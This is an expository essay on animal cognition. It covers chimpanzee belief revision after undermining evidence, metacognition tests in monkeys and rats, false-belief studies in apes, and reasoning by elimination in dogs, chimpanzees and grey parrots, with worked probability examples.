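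| Sensitivity to undermined evidence | An animal that picks out sweet food by its yellow colour sees someone switch on a yellow lamp, and stops relying on colour | It goes on choosing yellow food until enough of it turns out not to be sweet | Earlier disappointments under such a lamp, or a dislike of the lamp |

An animal can easily seem to be combining pieces of information when it is only following a chain of associations. A rat that has learned that a tone comes before a light, and later that the light comes before a shock, may freeze when it hears the tone. A chain could even explain why the well-fed chick avoids a hen's food call, since the call could remind it of food and food of the aggressive birds. The blocked route is a better test because the animal has to put the paths together in the right order, and it could not work out which way to turn from a chain of reminders alone.

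The lamp is the most demanding test in the table. Like the news about the turned signposts, it only undermines the evidence. If an animal stopped trusting the colour straight away, neither Wodeham's instinct nor the simple formula would explain its behaviour.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the animal may not have noticed the lamp or may not have cared enough about sweet food to change its choice. It may also believe that the food is sweet but be unable to tell when its evidence has become unreliable, as is often true of people. Before drawing a conclusion, an experimenter should check that the animal can see the lamp's effect and still wants the food. If so, and it keeps choosing yellow, the learned link is enough to explain its behaviour, though whether it also judges remains open.

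## Whether animals weigh evidence and correct their mistakes

A chimpanzee that hears something rattle inside a box will usually look for food there. If someone then takes a stone out of the box, the rattle is no longer a reason to expect food, because the stone could have made the noise. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment testing whether chimpanzees respond to this kind of information, and four simpler experiments that help show how much difference the stone makes.

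The chimpanzees live at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Between 15 and 23 of them took part in each experiment, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. In the basic procedure, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes, gave the chimpanzee a clue and let it choose. The experimenter then gave a second clue and let it choose again.

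### Strong and weak clues

Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice* reports that seeing the food was the strongest clue, hearing it move in a shaken box came next, and seeing only traces of it was the weakest. A rattle was therefore a weaker clue than food visible through a window in the other box, but a stronger one than crumbs near the other box. A chimpanzee could not do well just by always trusting rattles or always ignoring them.

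Two experiments varied the order of the clues. The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes if the strong clue came after the weak one, but to keep their first choice if it came before. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that among 15 chimpanzees, the order of the clues made a large difference in both experiments (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52). If order had no effect, differences that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

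Jan Engelmann, the study's senior author, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that the chimpanzees followed the stronger evidence about 80 per cent of the time, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. The anthropologist Brian Hare gave a slightly lower estimate in a commentary cited in the Financial Times' *Chimpanzees are better at reasoning than we thought*, writing that rational choices were two or three times as frequent as others, or 67 to 75 per cent of the total.

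These results rule out the possibility that the animals always followed the latest clue, since they would then have switched in both orders, or that they always kept their first choice, since they would then have switched in neither.

### Working out the odds

Schleihauf and her colleagues compared the choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. Some invented numbers show how such a model can work. Suppose the food is at first equally likely to be in box A or box B. There are crumbs next to A, which are twice as likely to be there if the food is in A as if it is in B, so they favour A by 2 to 1. Box B rattles, which favours B by 9 to 1.

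If the clues are independent, we can multiply their odds. The odds for A against B are 2/1 × 1/9 = 2/9, or 9 to 2 in favour of B, which gives B a probability of about 82 per cent. The order of the clues doesn't affect this result, but the animal has to change its choice only if the clue for A comes first.

| What happens | First choice | Odds at the end | What the animal should do |
|---|---|---|---|
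| Crumbs at A, then a rattle from B | A, at 2 to 1 | 9 to 2 for B | Switch to B |
| A rattle from B, then crumbs at A | B, at 9 to 1 | 9 to 2 for B | Stay with B |
| Both clues, then a stone that explains the rattle | B, at 9 to 2 | 2 to 1 for A | Switch to A |

In the last row, the rattle no longer counts as evidence. If a stone made the noise, the noise is equally likely wherever the food is, so the odds from the rattle drop from 9:1 to 1:1. The only remaining evidence is the crumbs, which favour A.

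An animal could produce the results in the first two rows without working out any odds. It would only need to follow the rule "go to the box with the stronger clue". To do this, it would have to rank the clues and remember the earlier one, but not consider how well either supports a conclusion. Engelmann did not regard these experiments as the demanding part of the study, and told Krywko that he thought "many other animals would pass this test".

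To find out whether the chimpanzees kept the weaker clue in mind, the researchers added a third box with no clue. They gave a strong clue for one box and a weak clue for another, then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over the box with none. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* reports Engelmann's interpretation that the chimpanzees had considered both clues, not just the stronger one. But they would have made the same choice if they had simply gone to the remaining box with the strongest clue. The result shows that they remembered the weak clue, and leaves open whether they had compared it with the strong one.

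Another experiment tested whether the chimpanzees could tell new evidence from old. After giving clues for both boxes, the experimenter either rattled the weakly supported box again or let the chimpanzee hear a second piece of food drop into it. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice when the clue was new. In the invented example, the odds are 9 to 2 for B. A new, independent clue that favours A by 5 to 1 would move them to 10 to 9 for A, just enough to switch. Hearing the same food rattle again should barely change the odds, if at all.

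A rule based only on the strongest clue does not predict this, because two weak clues would never add up to a strong one. But there are other explanations. The sound of food dropping may have been more convincing than a rattle. It may also have suggested that the box now held two pieces of food, making the box a better choice even if the chimpanzee was no surer where the first piece was. And a noise can lose its effect through repetition even if the listener doesn't recognise that it is redundant.

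### The stone, the leaf and the picture

The experiment with the stone tested how 22 chimpanzees responded to an undermining defeater, like the walker's news about the turned signposts. In the version with sounds, the chimpanzees heard one box rattle and, as Krywko describes it, saw a trail of peanuts leading to the other. They chose the box that rattled, and the experimenter then took either a stone or a leaf out of it.

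In the visual version, the chimpanzees chose a box after seeing food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a completely transparent one. Only the picture gave them a reason to doubt that they had seen real food.

The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the transparent screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between sounds and sights (p = .743). Engelmann told 404 Media that this was the most surprising result and that nobody had really believed the chimpanzees would do it.

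The rule "go to the box with the stronger clue" does not explain this result. The rattle was the stronger clue when the chimpanzee heard it, so an animal that remembered only how strong each clue had been would stay with the rattling box. The rule fits the result only if it includes an exception for rattles caused by something other than food. An animal that can apply this exception the first time it is needed already responds to what the rattle was evidence of.

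A simpler alternative is that the chimpanzees avoid any box from which someone has just taken something inedible. The leaf result counts against this, because chimpanzees don't particularly want leaves either, yet taking one out had less effect. A stone, unlike a leaf, can make a loud rattle. The chimpanzees may still have had some earlier experience of stones in boxes, or disliked stones more than leaves. But neither possibility would explain the similar result with the picture, where the experimenter took nothing out of the box.

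### Did the stone undermine the evidence or override it?

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, make a different objection, that the new evidence in the chimpanzee study overrides the old evidence instead of undermining it. New evidence overrides old evidence when it is evidence that the belief is false. If a friend says it is raining and you look outside and see that it isn't, what you see overrides her report. Learning that she is often wrong about the weather would only undermine it.

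On their reading, the chimpanzee might take the stone to show that the box contains a stone and therefore no food. It would then be replacing one belief about the box with another, as the gazelle at the waterhole does when it hears a rustle. Both readings predict a switch. In the invented example, cancelling the rattle leaves odds of 2 to 1 for A. If the animal instead keeps the rattle's 9 to 1 for B but takes the stone as 20 to 1 evidence against B, the odds for A are 2/9 × 20/1 = 40/9, so it should still go to A.

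The leaf complicates the overriding interpretation. If the chimpanzee reasoned that a box with one thing in it has no room for another, the leaf should have been as bad a sign as the stone. To treat them differently, the chimpanzee presumably has to connect the object with the noise, so that the stone, unlike the leaf, would explain the rattle. It might still conclude that the box contains no food, which is more than the stone strictly shows.

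A third box could help to separate the two readings. Suppose box A rattles, box B has crumbs and box C has no clue. The experimenter takes a stone out of A, removes B and lets the chimpanzee choose between A and C. If the stone only cancels the effect of the rattle, the chimpanzee has no reason to prefer either box, and a group should split about evenly. If chimpanzees take the stone as evidence that A has no food, most of them should choose C.

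### Whether the chimpanzees thought about their own beliefs

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence metacognitively, as part of a reflective process. Metacognition is monitoring or assessing one's own mental states. The experiment with the stone is their best evidence for it, but a chimpanzee could pass that test without thinking about any mental state.

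A chimpanzee could stop expecting food because it thinks *that stone made the noise*, which is a thought about a stone and a noise. If it instead thought *my reason for believing that there was food was a bad one*, it would be thinking about its own belief, but it would make the same choice. Engelmann (2025) argued in a series of posts that the chimpanzees explicitly represent the "evidential relation", which he described as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. But food can cause a rattle whether or not anyone treats the rattle as evidence, so an animal could represent this connection without representing the rattle *as* a reason for its belief.

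Psychologists outside the study were mostly impressed. Cathal O'Madagain, who has also studied how apes handle conflicting evidence, told Live Science that the test with the defeater shows a kind of rationality that the first two experiments do not, because the chimpanzees had to keep track of their original information. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds, agrees that the results suggest reflection. He is agnostic about its form, and thinks the chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. If so, their thinking would resemble Dummett's proto-thoughts in form, though it would also include keeping track of what caused an earlier noise.

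O'Madagain's point holds even if the word "metacognition" is too strong. Aquinas allowed that an animal could replace one judgment with another but not correct one. A chimpanzee that gives up a judgment because the evidence for it has gone is doing more than replacing it, since what it learns about the stone matters only because of the earlier rattle. Whether the chimpanzee recognises that it was wrong is a separate question. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness means being really aware of why one holds a belief, and she takes the switch after the defeater as evidence that chimpanzees have this awareness. Melis and Monsó set a lower standard, on which an animal can assess evidence without thinking about its own beliefs. The experiment supports their kind of reflection considerably more than hers.

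The researchers have since tested whether chimpanzees take account of what others know. In this study, also with 22 chimpanzees, a subject chose one of two boxes, with or without evidence, and a competitor then chose the other. The subject could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when the subject could not see what that evidence was. Subjects changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when the roles were reversed.

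This result was only just significant (p = .043, where the usual threshold is .05). The comparison also changes both the subject's evidence and the competitor's. A chimpanzee that ignored its competitor would produce the same difference if it abandoned guesses more readily than choices based on evidence. A fairer comparison would keep the subject's evidence the same and vary only the competitor's.

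### Learning that a source is unreliable

Melis and Monsó had already looked for signs of undermining defeaters in studies designed for other purposes. In one from 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth used hidden loudspeakers to play recordings of a vervet monkey's *wrr* call, which signals that another group is nearby, when no other group was there. After many repetitions, the listeners paid little attention to this monkey's *wrr* calls but still responded fully to those of other monkeys. They also soon dismissed her *chutter* calls, which signal an aggressive encounter with another group.

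The listeners may have learned that this monkey was unreliable about other groups. But in the new situation they only paid less attention to her, and a listener that had judged her unreliable might have ignored her from the start. They may instead have lost interest in her voice, or in those of her calls that have similar meanings.

In another study, a person pointed to one of two containers. At first, dogs found food by following the pointing, but then the person began to point to the empty container. When the person later pointed to the food again, the dogs tended not to follow. They did follow a new person who took over at this stage, so they had not just grown tired of the task. Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs may have thought of the first person in particular as unreliable.

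Niederl and Virányi explain the same behaviour by the loss of a learned association. Each time the dog followed the person's finger to an empty container, it associated that person's pointing less strongly with food. It had no such history with the new person, so it followed their pointing, as dogs generally do. Neither response requires the dog to assess anyone's reliability.

The Acquisition Problem is that an animal usually has to be misled to find out that a source is unreliable, and every disappointment is itself an overriding defeater. If the experiment trains the animal with the same person, gesture and food that it later uses in the test, simple learning can explain the animal's caution. This is a problem for the best of the studies that Melis and Monsó cite. Niederl and Virányi suggest that much the same problem affects the chimpanzee study, since they think the new evidence there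 was overriding too. But the chimpanzees did not have to learn about the stone from a series of failed choices, so it is less clear that simple learning explains why they switched.

The two sides also disagree about an experiment on appearance and reality. Chimpanzees saw a large grape and a small one go into two boxes, one with a magnifying lens in front and the other with a minimising lens, so that the small grape looked bigger. Every chimpanzee learned to choose the grape that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó take this as evidence that the chimpanzees understood that the lenses affected how the grapes looked, since chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn a rule such as "choose the smaller one to get the bigger one". Niederl and Virányi reply that the chimpanzees needed only a narrower rule about grapes *in the boxes*, which they could learn from a few disappointments. The chimpanzees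 did less well when a mirror made a group of grapes look more numerous, though some passed.

In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues tried to deal with part of this difficulty by having informants use several actions to indicate where a reward was, such as crouching, lifting something and making a sound. Two-year-old children, dogs and pigs watched one informant who was always right and another who was right only half the time. A subject that had judged the second informant unreliable should have been less willing to follow a new action from that person than from the reliable one.

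The children and the animals did not show this selective distrust. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* notes that children of four or five have responded to undermining defeaters in other research, when someone told them the relevant information. Being told is much quicker than working it out from repeated failures. An informant who is right half the time is also fairly good by some standards, and a pig may not be motivated to track her record. The failure therefore does not show that dogs or pigs are incapable of such distrust, and two-year-olds, who already have some language, failed the same test.

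Niederl and Virányi propose that an animal could learn, without speech, to distrust an informant who had never misled it, by watching how others respond to that informant. They also propose testing whether animals respond to other facts that change how strong a reason is. In one example, an animal can reach food through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one, and the opaque tunnel is better only when a competitor is watching. The animal would learn separately that the tunnels lead to food, that one is opaque, and that the person watching is a competitor. If it chose the opaque tunnel the first time all three facts came together, earlier rewards for doing so in that situation could not explain the choice.

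### Monitoring uncertainty

Other experiments test more directly whether animals monitor how sure they are. In a study by O'Madagain and colleagues, apes chose between two boxes after seeing the rewards through a window. The experimenter then turned the boxes to reveal a second window, sometimes with a lens that changed the rewards' apparent sizes. The apes could look into the boxes from above before making their final choice, and they were more likely to look when the two views conflicted. Melis and Monsó see this as a step towards reflection, but they accept that the apes may not have thought about the evidence itself.

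Robert Hampton tested memory in rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, and after a delay it could either take a test on it for a good reward or decline for a less attractive one. Monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not avoid. They declined more often when Hampton showed no picture and they had nothing to remember. Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal found a similar pattern in rats in 2007. Their rats had to classify noises as short or long, and tended to decline the test when a noise was close to the boundary between the two.

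Associative learning explains the rats' choices well. Suppose that a correct answer earns ten pellets, a wrong one earns nothing and declining the test earns six. If a rat is right nine times out of ten about very short noises, it averages nine pellets by taking the test. If it is right only half the time about medium noises, it averages five. A rat that has learned how many pellets to expect after each noise will decline after medium ones, without needing to notice that it feels unsure.

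The monkeys' behavior is harder to explain this way, because the picture is no longer there when they decide. But a faint memory can act as a cue, just as a medium noise does. A monkey could learn that it does badly on the test whenever no picture comes to mind, and respond to that as to any other sign of a poor reward.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust, in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), accepts that animals may respond to such cues but holds that doing so can be genuine metacognition. On her view, an animal can evaluate its own mental activity through feelings, such as a sense that remembering is going smoothly, and use them to decide what to do. It does not need to represent that it has a memory or a belief. A person with a name on the tip of her tongue has a similar feeling before she forms any opinion about her memory.

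The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "metacognition", but there is also a difference that can be tested. An animal that has only learned which noises or pictures lead to poor rewards should have to start again with a new kind of task, whereas one that relies on a general feeling of uncertainty should be able to use it there too. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace reported in 2007 that monkeys that had learned to bet on their perceptual judgments went on betting appropriately when the task changed to one of memory. This is evidence against the monkeys having learned only associations with particular stimuli, but it is compatible with a learned response to an internal cue such as hesitation, which is close to what Proust has in mind.

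Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward in place of its contents. Chimpanzees that could not see where the food went were more likely to accept. To check that the effect did not depend simply on whether they had a view, the researchers blocked the view throughout another experiment, varied how many places the food could be in, and found the same effect.

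The title claims that chimpanzees recognise that their guesses could be wrong. A more cautious interpretation is that they represent how likely the food is to be in the cup. If the hidden food is worth one and a half times the certain reward, an even chance of getting it is worth only three quarters of that reward, so the animal should take the certain reward. Carruthers has defended an explanation of this kind, in which animals in such tests have beliefs of different strengths but no thoughts about those beliefs. This would still be a significant ability, and it would be compatible with Marcus's claim that a dog can be less confident without being aware that it lacks knowledge.

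### Whether apes expect others to act on false beliefs

Animals might understand that others can be mistaken even if they cannot examine their own beliefs. Davidson thought that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be false, and that only a creature with language can grasp this. An ape that attributes a false belief to someone else would be a counterexample to his claim about language.

In 2016 Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues showed videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked where they looked. In one video, a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away fetching a stick, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then runs off. The man returns to search. Most of the apes that looked at either haystack before he reached it looked first at the one where he had last seen the figure. Since the apes had seen the figure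 leave, they could not have looked there expecting to find it.

Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might have responded to colours and movements in the video without thinking about the man's mind. Krupenye and his colleagues then made a version in which moving shapes replaced the people. The apes looked ahead much less often and showed no significant preference for the correct place. This result makes Heyes's explanation less likely, though a duller video might also have given the apes less reason to predict anything.

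The apes may instead have learned a rule about behaviour, such as that people search where they last saw a thing. In 2019, Kano and colleagues tested this by letting some apes find out that a screen was opaque, and others that a screen that looked the same from a distance was translucent. The apes then watched a video of a person behind such a screen. Melis and Monsó report that those that had experienced the screen as opaque were more likely to anticipate that the person could not see through it. All the apes saw the same kind of scene, so a rule based only on how people visibly behave would not explain the difference. The apes had to use their own experience of the screen to predict what someone else would do.

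The apes may still have represented only what the person could see. In another study, chimpanzees preferred to steal food from a container whose lid they knew to be opaque, because the experimenter would not see them. This requires an idea of what someone can see, but not of false belief. Predicting that a person will search in a *particular* wrong place seems to require more, unless the ape simply associates a person with the last place where that person saw the thing they want.

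Not every test has given a positive result. In a 2008 study by Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, chimpanzees competing for food distinguished competitors that knew where the food was from those that did not, but failed to take account of a competitor's false belief. Some researchers have concluded that apes understand knowledge and ignorance but not belief. Results from tests that rely on where a subject looks have also been difficult to reproduce in human children and adults, which is a reason to be cautious about using these tests with small groups of apes. However, a 2020 study by Taketsugu Hayashi and colleagues found that macaques also tended to look where a mistaken person would search.

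*Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026) re-examines the evidence and argues that it better fits the view that primates attribute beliefs to others than the view that they attribute only knowledge. It recommends "cautious optimism" until there is more research. That is reasonable for apes, given the experiment with the screens, but the evidence that they attribute beliefs is much less secure than the evidence that they keep track of what others can see.

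Even if the optimists are wrong and no ape has any idea of a false belief, this would show that apes have no beliefs only if Davidson was right that believing requires that idea. Rowlands and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, reject that requirement for much the same reason as Carruthers. In their example, a dog called Hugo finds a large bullfrog on the patio and freezes for about thirty seconds. Hugo needs to be aware of the patio and the frog to be surprised, but he doesn't need to be aware of his own belief about them.

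## Whether animals reason by elimination

An animal could respond sensibly to evidence without drawing a logical conclusion from it. The oldest argument that some animals do draw them is a story that ancient writers credit to Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC. A hunting dog loses sight of its prey and reaches a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing.

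The dog seems to have used a disjunctive syllogism, an inference of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". With three paths, the dog would reason that the quarry took one of them, that it did not take the first or the second, and that it therefore took the third.

Chrysippus's own text is lost. The Stoics were sceptical about animal reason, so he probably meant only to illustrate a form of argument that they considered too obvious to need proof. Aberdein's *Logic for Dogs* quotes the version by the later sceptic Sextus Empiricus, in which Chrysippus says that the dog "in effect" reasons. Sextus used the story against the Stoics. He suggested that if dogs can manage syllogisms, the human intellect is not so superior, and humans have less reason to assume that their own way of perceiving the world is the correct one.

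In 1615, scholars at Cambridge debated before King James I whether dogs could make syllogisms. Matthew Wren argued that the dog in the story simply finds the right path by scent. Samuel Taylor Coleridge later explained that it could do this without lowering its nose if a breeze carried the scent from the last path. This is a good reason to doubt the story, but it doesn't settle whether any animal reasons by elimination, because an experimenter can set a similar problem in which smell is no help.

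Thomas Aquinas accepted that the dog takes the third path without sniffing, but said that it acts only "as if" it were using a disjunctive syllogism. Since dogs lack reason, he thought, God must have given them a natural inclination to go through certain orderly processes. His evidence was that all members of a species act alike, as when every swallow builds the same kind of nest. This is weak evidence, since dogs might all behave alike at a fork because they can all reason. Gregory of Rimini, who was more willing to credit animals with judgment, agreed that the dog judges that its prey took the remaining path, but he too said that it judges only "as if" it were arguing.

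Roger Bacon claimed to have seen a similar case himself. A cat could not catch the fish in a stone water tank, so it pulled out the stopper, let the water drain and took the fish from the dry bottom. Bacon thought the cat had gone through a series of thoughts in the right order to reach its goal, but he denied that it had arranged premises and drawn a conclusion from them. On this view, an animal's thinking can be orderly without having the form of an argument, though Bacon did not explain in any detail how this would work.

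### A map with probabilities

In *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, Rescorla (2009) bases an explanation of this kind on modern robotics. He suggests that the dog has a mental map and updates how likely the quarry is to be in different places on it.

Suppose the dog at first considers the three paths equally likely, and that it picks up the scent nine times out of ten on the path the quarry has taken. If it smells nothing on a path, that path becomes ten times less likely relative to the others. The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so the probabilities of the other paths rise.

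| What the dog has done | First path | Second path | Third path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sniffed yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Found no scent on the first path | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| Found no scent on the second path either | 8% | 8% | 83% |

At 83 per cent, the dog may do better to run than to spend time sniffing again. It then behaves as it does in the story, even if no breeze carries scent from the third path.

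The difference lies in what Rescorla calls logical form. According to the summary of his chapter in a collection edited by Lurz (2009), human beliefs have logical form, and people reason deductively in ways sensitive to it. Someone who knows her keys are in her coat or her bag, and finds they are not in her coat, can conclude they are in her bag. She could reason the same way about who ate the cake, because the inference depends only on "or" and "not". The dog's map contains places, each with a probability, and a procedure for changing the probabilities, but it has no "or" or "not".

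If a dog with a less reliable nose stopped to sniff the third path, that would not show which kind of reasoning it was using. If it detected the scent only half the time and found none on the first two paths, the probability that the quarry took the third would be just 50 per cent, so a dog that reasoned with probabilities should stop to sniff. But a dog that reasoned with "or" and "not" might also stop, because it would be less sure that the quarry had not taken the first two paths.

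John Watson and others tested real dogs on a problem much like the one in the story, in an experiment described in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018). A person carried a toy behind three barriers and came out with empty hands, but the toy was not behind any of them. Five-year-old children went from the second barrier to the third more quickly than from the first to the second. Dogs went more slowly, as if they were losing interest. Both explanations imply that a dog should be surer of the last barrier than of the one before, so this result is evidence against both, at least for these dogs. It is not conclusive, since a dog could be surer where the toy is and still be discouraged by two failures.

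### Why two cups are not enough

The psychologist Josep Call introduced the most common test of elimination in 2004. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups and then shows the animal that one cup is empty. In almost every species tested, some individuals then chose the other cup, as did children as young as 17 months.

An animal could succeed at this task without using a disjunctive syllogism. It might simply avoid the empty cup and so choose the other one. Or it might think of the food as *maybe* in the first cup and *maybe* in the second. When it sees that the first is empty, it rules that cup out and is left with the second, but becomes no surer that the food is there, whereas a disjunctive syllogism would make it certain.

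To separate these possibilities, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used four cups, with A and B forming one pair and C and D the other. The experimenter works behind a screen to hide one reward in each pair, then shows that A is empty. Each cup starts with a one-half chance of holding a reward. Once A is known to be empty, B must hold a reward, while the chances for C and D remain one half. An animal that uses this information fully should choose B, whereas one that only rules out A should choose B, C and D about equally often.

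Children of two and a half chose the certain cup 36 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. Three-year-olds chose it 58 per cent of the time and five-year-olds 76 per cent. The youngest children's failure suggests that toddlers who pass the test with two cups need not be using "or" and "not".

An animal could also pass the four-cup test by learning to choose whichever cup is next to the empty one. Pepperberg and her colleagues therefore added two kinds of trial in which this habit and inference lead to different choices.

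| Strategy | Standard trial: a nut in each pair, A empty | No nut in A or B, A empty | A nut in A or B, a better treat in C or D, A empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross off the empty cup | B, C or D equally | C or D | C or D, for the better treat |
| Choose the cup next to the empty one | B | B | B |
| Work out what each pair must contain | B | C or D | B for a sure nut, or C or D as a gamble |

### Griffin and the other parrots

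The subject was Griffin, a grey parrot who was 20 years old when the experiments began. He could use English words for objects, colours and shapes, but had no words for "or", "not", "and" or "if".

Griffin first did a test with three cups, one alone and two in a pair. The experimenters hid one nut in the single cup and another in one of the paired cups, so the single cup was certain to hold a nut and each paired cup had a one-half chance. He chose the single cup on 33 of 40 trials, and on all 20 when they repeated the test more than two years later. Five-year-olds choose it about 72 per cent of the time.

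On the standard four-cup trials he was right 15 times out of 16, then 13 out of 16, then 15 out of 16. When the experimenters put no nut in the pair with the empty cup, he chose from the other pair on six of eight trials. On the other two he chose the empty cup itself, never the one next to it. When the other pair held a Skittle, a sweet he especially liked, he gambled on that pair in five of eight trials. Gambling made sense if he valued a Skittle more than twice as much as a nut, since he had only an even chance of finding it.

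He can't have made these choices by always going to the cup next to the empty one. The eight trials with Skittles are slightly less clear than the others, because the experimenters secretly put sweets in both cups on two of them to encourage him. But he chose to gamble on the first of these trials, before he could find that out.

Griffin had also done about 60 earlier trials with four cups over two years. He did badly on them because he preferred certain colours and had an injured foot that made it hard to reach one side. The food in those trials was always in the cup paired with the empty one, so he could have learned something from them, although his choices did not improve at the time.

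A single bird with two decades of training might also be unusual, so Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2025) repeated the work with three more grey parrots in *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*. In an article for the bird-food company Lafeber, Pepperberg reports that all three did at least as well as five-year-old children on the tests with three and four cups. One of them, Athena, had not taken several of the earlier tests that Griffin and the other two had taken.

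Parrots may do better than young children partly because they remember more. Griffin keeps track of hidden objects that change places about as well as human adults and far better than seven-year-olds. But memory is probably not the whole explanation, because children aged three to five do about equally well on the three-cup and four-cup tests, even though the four-cup test requires more memory.

*The Lower Bounds of Belief* cites Griffin's results as part of its evidence for a language of thought. Pepperberg and colleagues, more cautiously, say that the results fit the view that Griffin thinks with "or" and "not", but they also suggest that he might picture the nuts in each pair and cross out a location when he sees that it is empty. If he keeps the two pictures separate and updates the right one, he needs no mental symbol for "not". Rescorla's kind of explanation would also work. If a map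 records one nut per pair, finding A empty would shift all the probability from A to B and leave C and D unchanged.

### Chimpanzees and two possibilities

Apes have done worse than Griffin on tests like these. In one study, Call and Malinda Carpenter let apes look into three tubes, one of which held a treat. Apes that had found two tubes empty could have chosen the third without looking, and they did so 13.9 per cent of the time. But they chose without looking further almost as often, 12.5 per cent of the time, when they had found only one tube empty and could not yet have worked out where the treat was. So there is no sign that ruling out two tubes made them surer of the third. However, looking took little effort, so the apes may have checked the third tube even if they were sure the treat was there.

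Daniel Hanus and Call found that chimpanzees took a certain reward over a one-half chance only 44 per cent of the time. The chimpanzees may have guessed which of the two uncertain cups held the food and then treated the guess as settled. The cup they guessed would then seem as good as the certain one, and they would choose the certain one about half the time. Young children make a similar mistake. Researchers told three- and four-year-olds that they would put either a toy frog or a toy lion in a box out of sight, then asked whether the children would know which was inside. The children said yes and named one.

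If chimpanzees settle on one guess, they should also fail to prepare for two outcomes at once. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf seemed to confirm this in 2016. They dropped a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so it could fall out of either of two openings. Four-year-olds often put a hand under each, but apes and younger children almost always covered only one. Over 12 trials, just one ape covered both.

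Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, object that chimpanzees do not naturally catch things in their palms. They also point out that the ball's path was still undecided when the apes had to act, and that human adults find undecided outcomes harder to reason about than outcomes that are already settled but unknown to them.

In one experiment, researchers hid a piece of apple in one of two containers on separate platforms. A single rope ran through both platforms, with its two ends in the chimpanzee's room. A chimpanzee that pulled both ends together got both containers, but if it pulled only one end, the other slid out of reach. Six chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when the containers were opaque than when they were transparent (p = .003). In a second experiment, both containers were opaque, and nine chimpanzees pulled both ends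 more often when they had not seen where the apple went than when they had (p = .044).

The second experiment shows that the chimpanzees did not simply search every opaque container, but its result is only just statistically significant. Engelmann and his colleagues also checked whether the chimpanzees thought each container held a piece of apple. The chimpanzees were less likely to open the second container if they had found food in the first, which suggests that they expected only one piece. A chimpanzee already holding apple may also be in less of a hurry to look for more.

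Later experiments suggest the tube test underestimated chimpanzees. *Simple experiment shows chimpanzees can prepare for alternative outcomes of events* (2023) describes a study by Engelmann and others in which an object came down a tube and could knock a treat off a shelf unless the chimpanzee held the shelf. With a straight tube, all the chimpanzees held the shelf it would hit. With a Y-shaped tube, which could send the object to either of two shelves, 13 of 15 held both. Here the outcome was still undecided when they acted. Other researchers tested chimpanzees alone and in pairs on a version of the original catching task and found that over half covered both openings without help.

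Engelmann and his colleagues argue that only a chimpanzee that represents both possibilities at once would pull both ends of the rope. This may be right, but the chimpanzee need not represent them as *alternatives*. It might have two separate, moderate expectations, one of food in the left container and one of food in the right, each giving it a reason to pull one end. When it has seen where the apple went, one expectation is strong and the other close to zero, so it pulls only one end. The same explanation works for the shelves. Neither task requires the chimpanzee to conclude that the food must be in one place because it is not in the other.

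### Negation without crossing out

The simpler explanations of Griffin's success rely on ruling out a location, so a better test of "not" would have no locations to rule out. Pepperberg and her colleagues suggest teaching a parrot that one particular thing predicts a reward on the left and anything else predicts a reward on the right. In several attempts to find this ability in human infants, they learned the positive rule but not the negative one.

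Isabelle Dautriche and colleagues reported an experiment in 2022 that comes closer to such a test. They taught baboons to connect a cue, such as a blue patch, with everything that was not blue. They also taught the baboons that the patch alone stood for blue things and that the patch with an extra mark stood for things of other colours. The mark seemed to work like the "not" in "not blue".

But a baboon could learn the first task by choosing whatever does not match the patch, as some of the honeybees did when they picked the corridor of a different colour. The mark could then be a signal to switch from matching to mismatching. Such a signal is arguably a simple kind of negation, especially if a baboon applies it correctly to a colour it has never seen with the mark. But it would only turn "blue" into "not blue", without negating a complete thought, which Bermúdez says animals cannot do.

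### When "or" and "not" would be needed

None of these experiments requires an animal to have "or" and "not" as separate parts of its thoughts, but the four-cup test requires more than the others. An animal can't pass it just by having an independent expectation about each cup, because seeing that A is empty would not change its expectation about B. The parrots must connect the two cups in a pair, so that they expect a nut in one more strongly when they expect it less in the other. At least for hidden food, this connection lets them draw the conclusions that "or" would.

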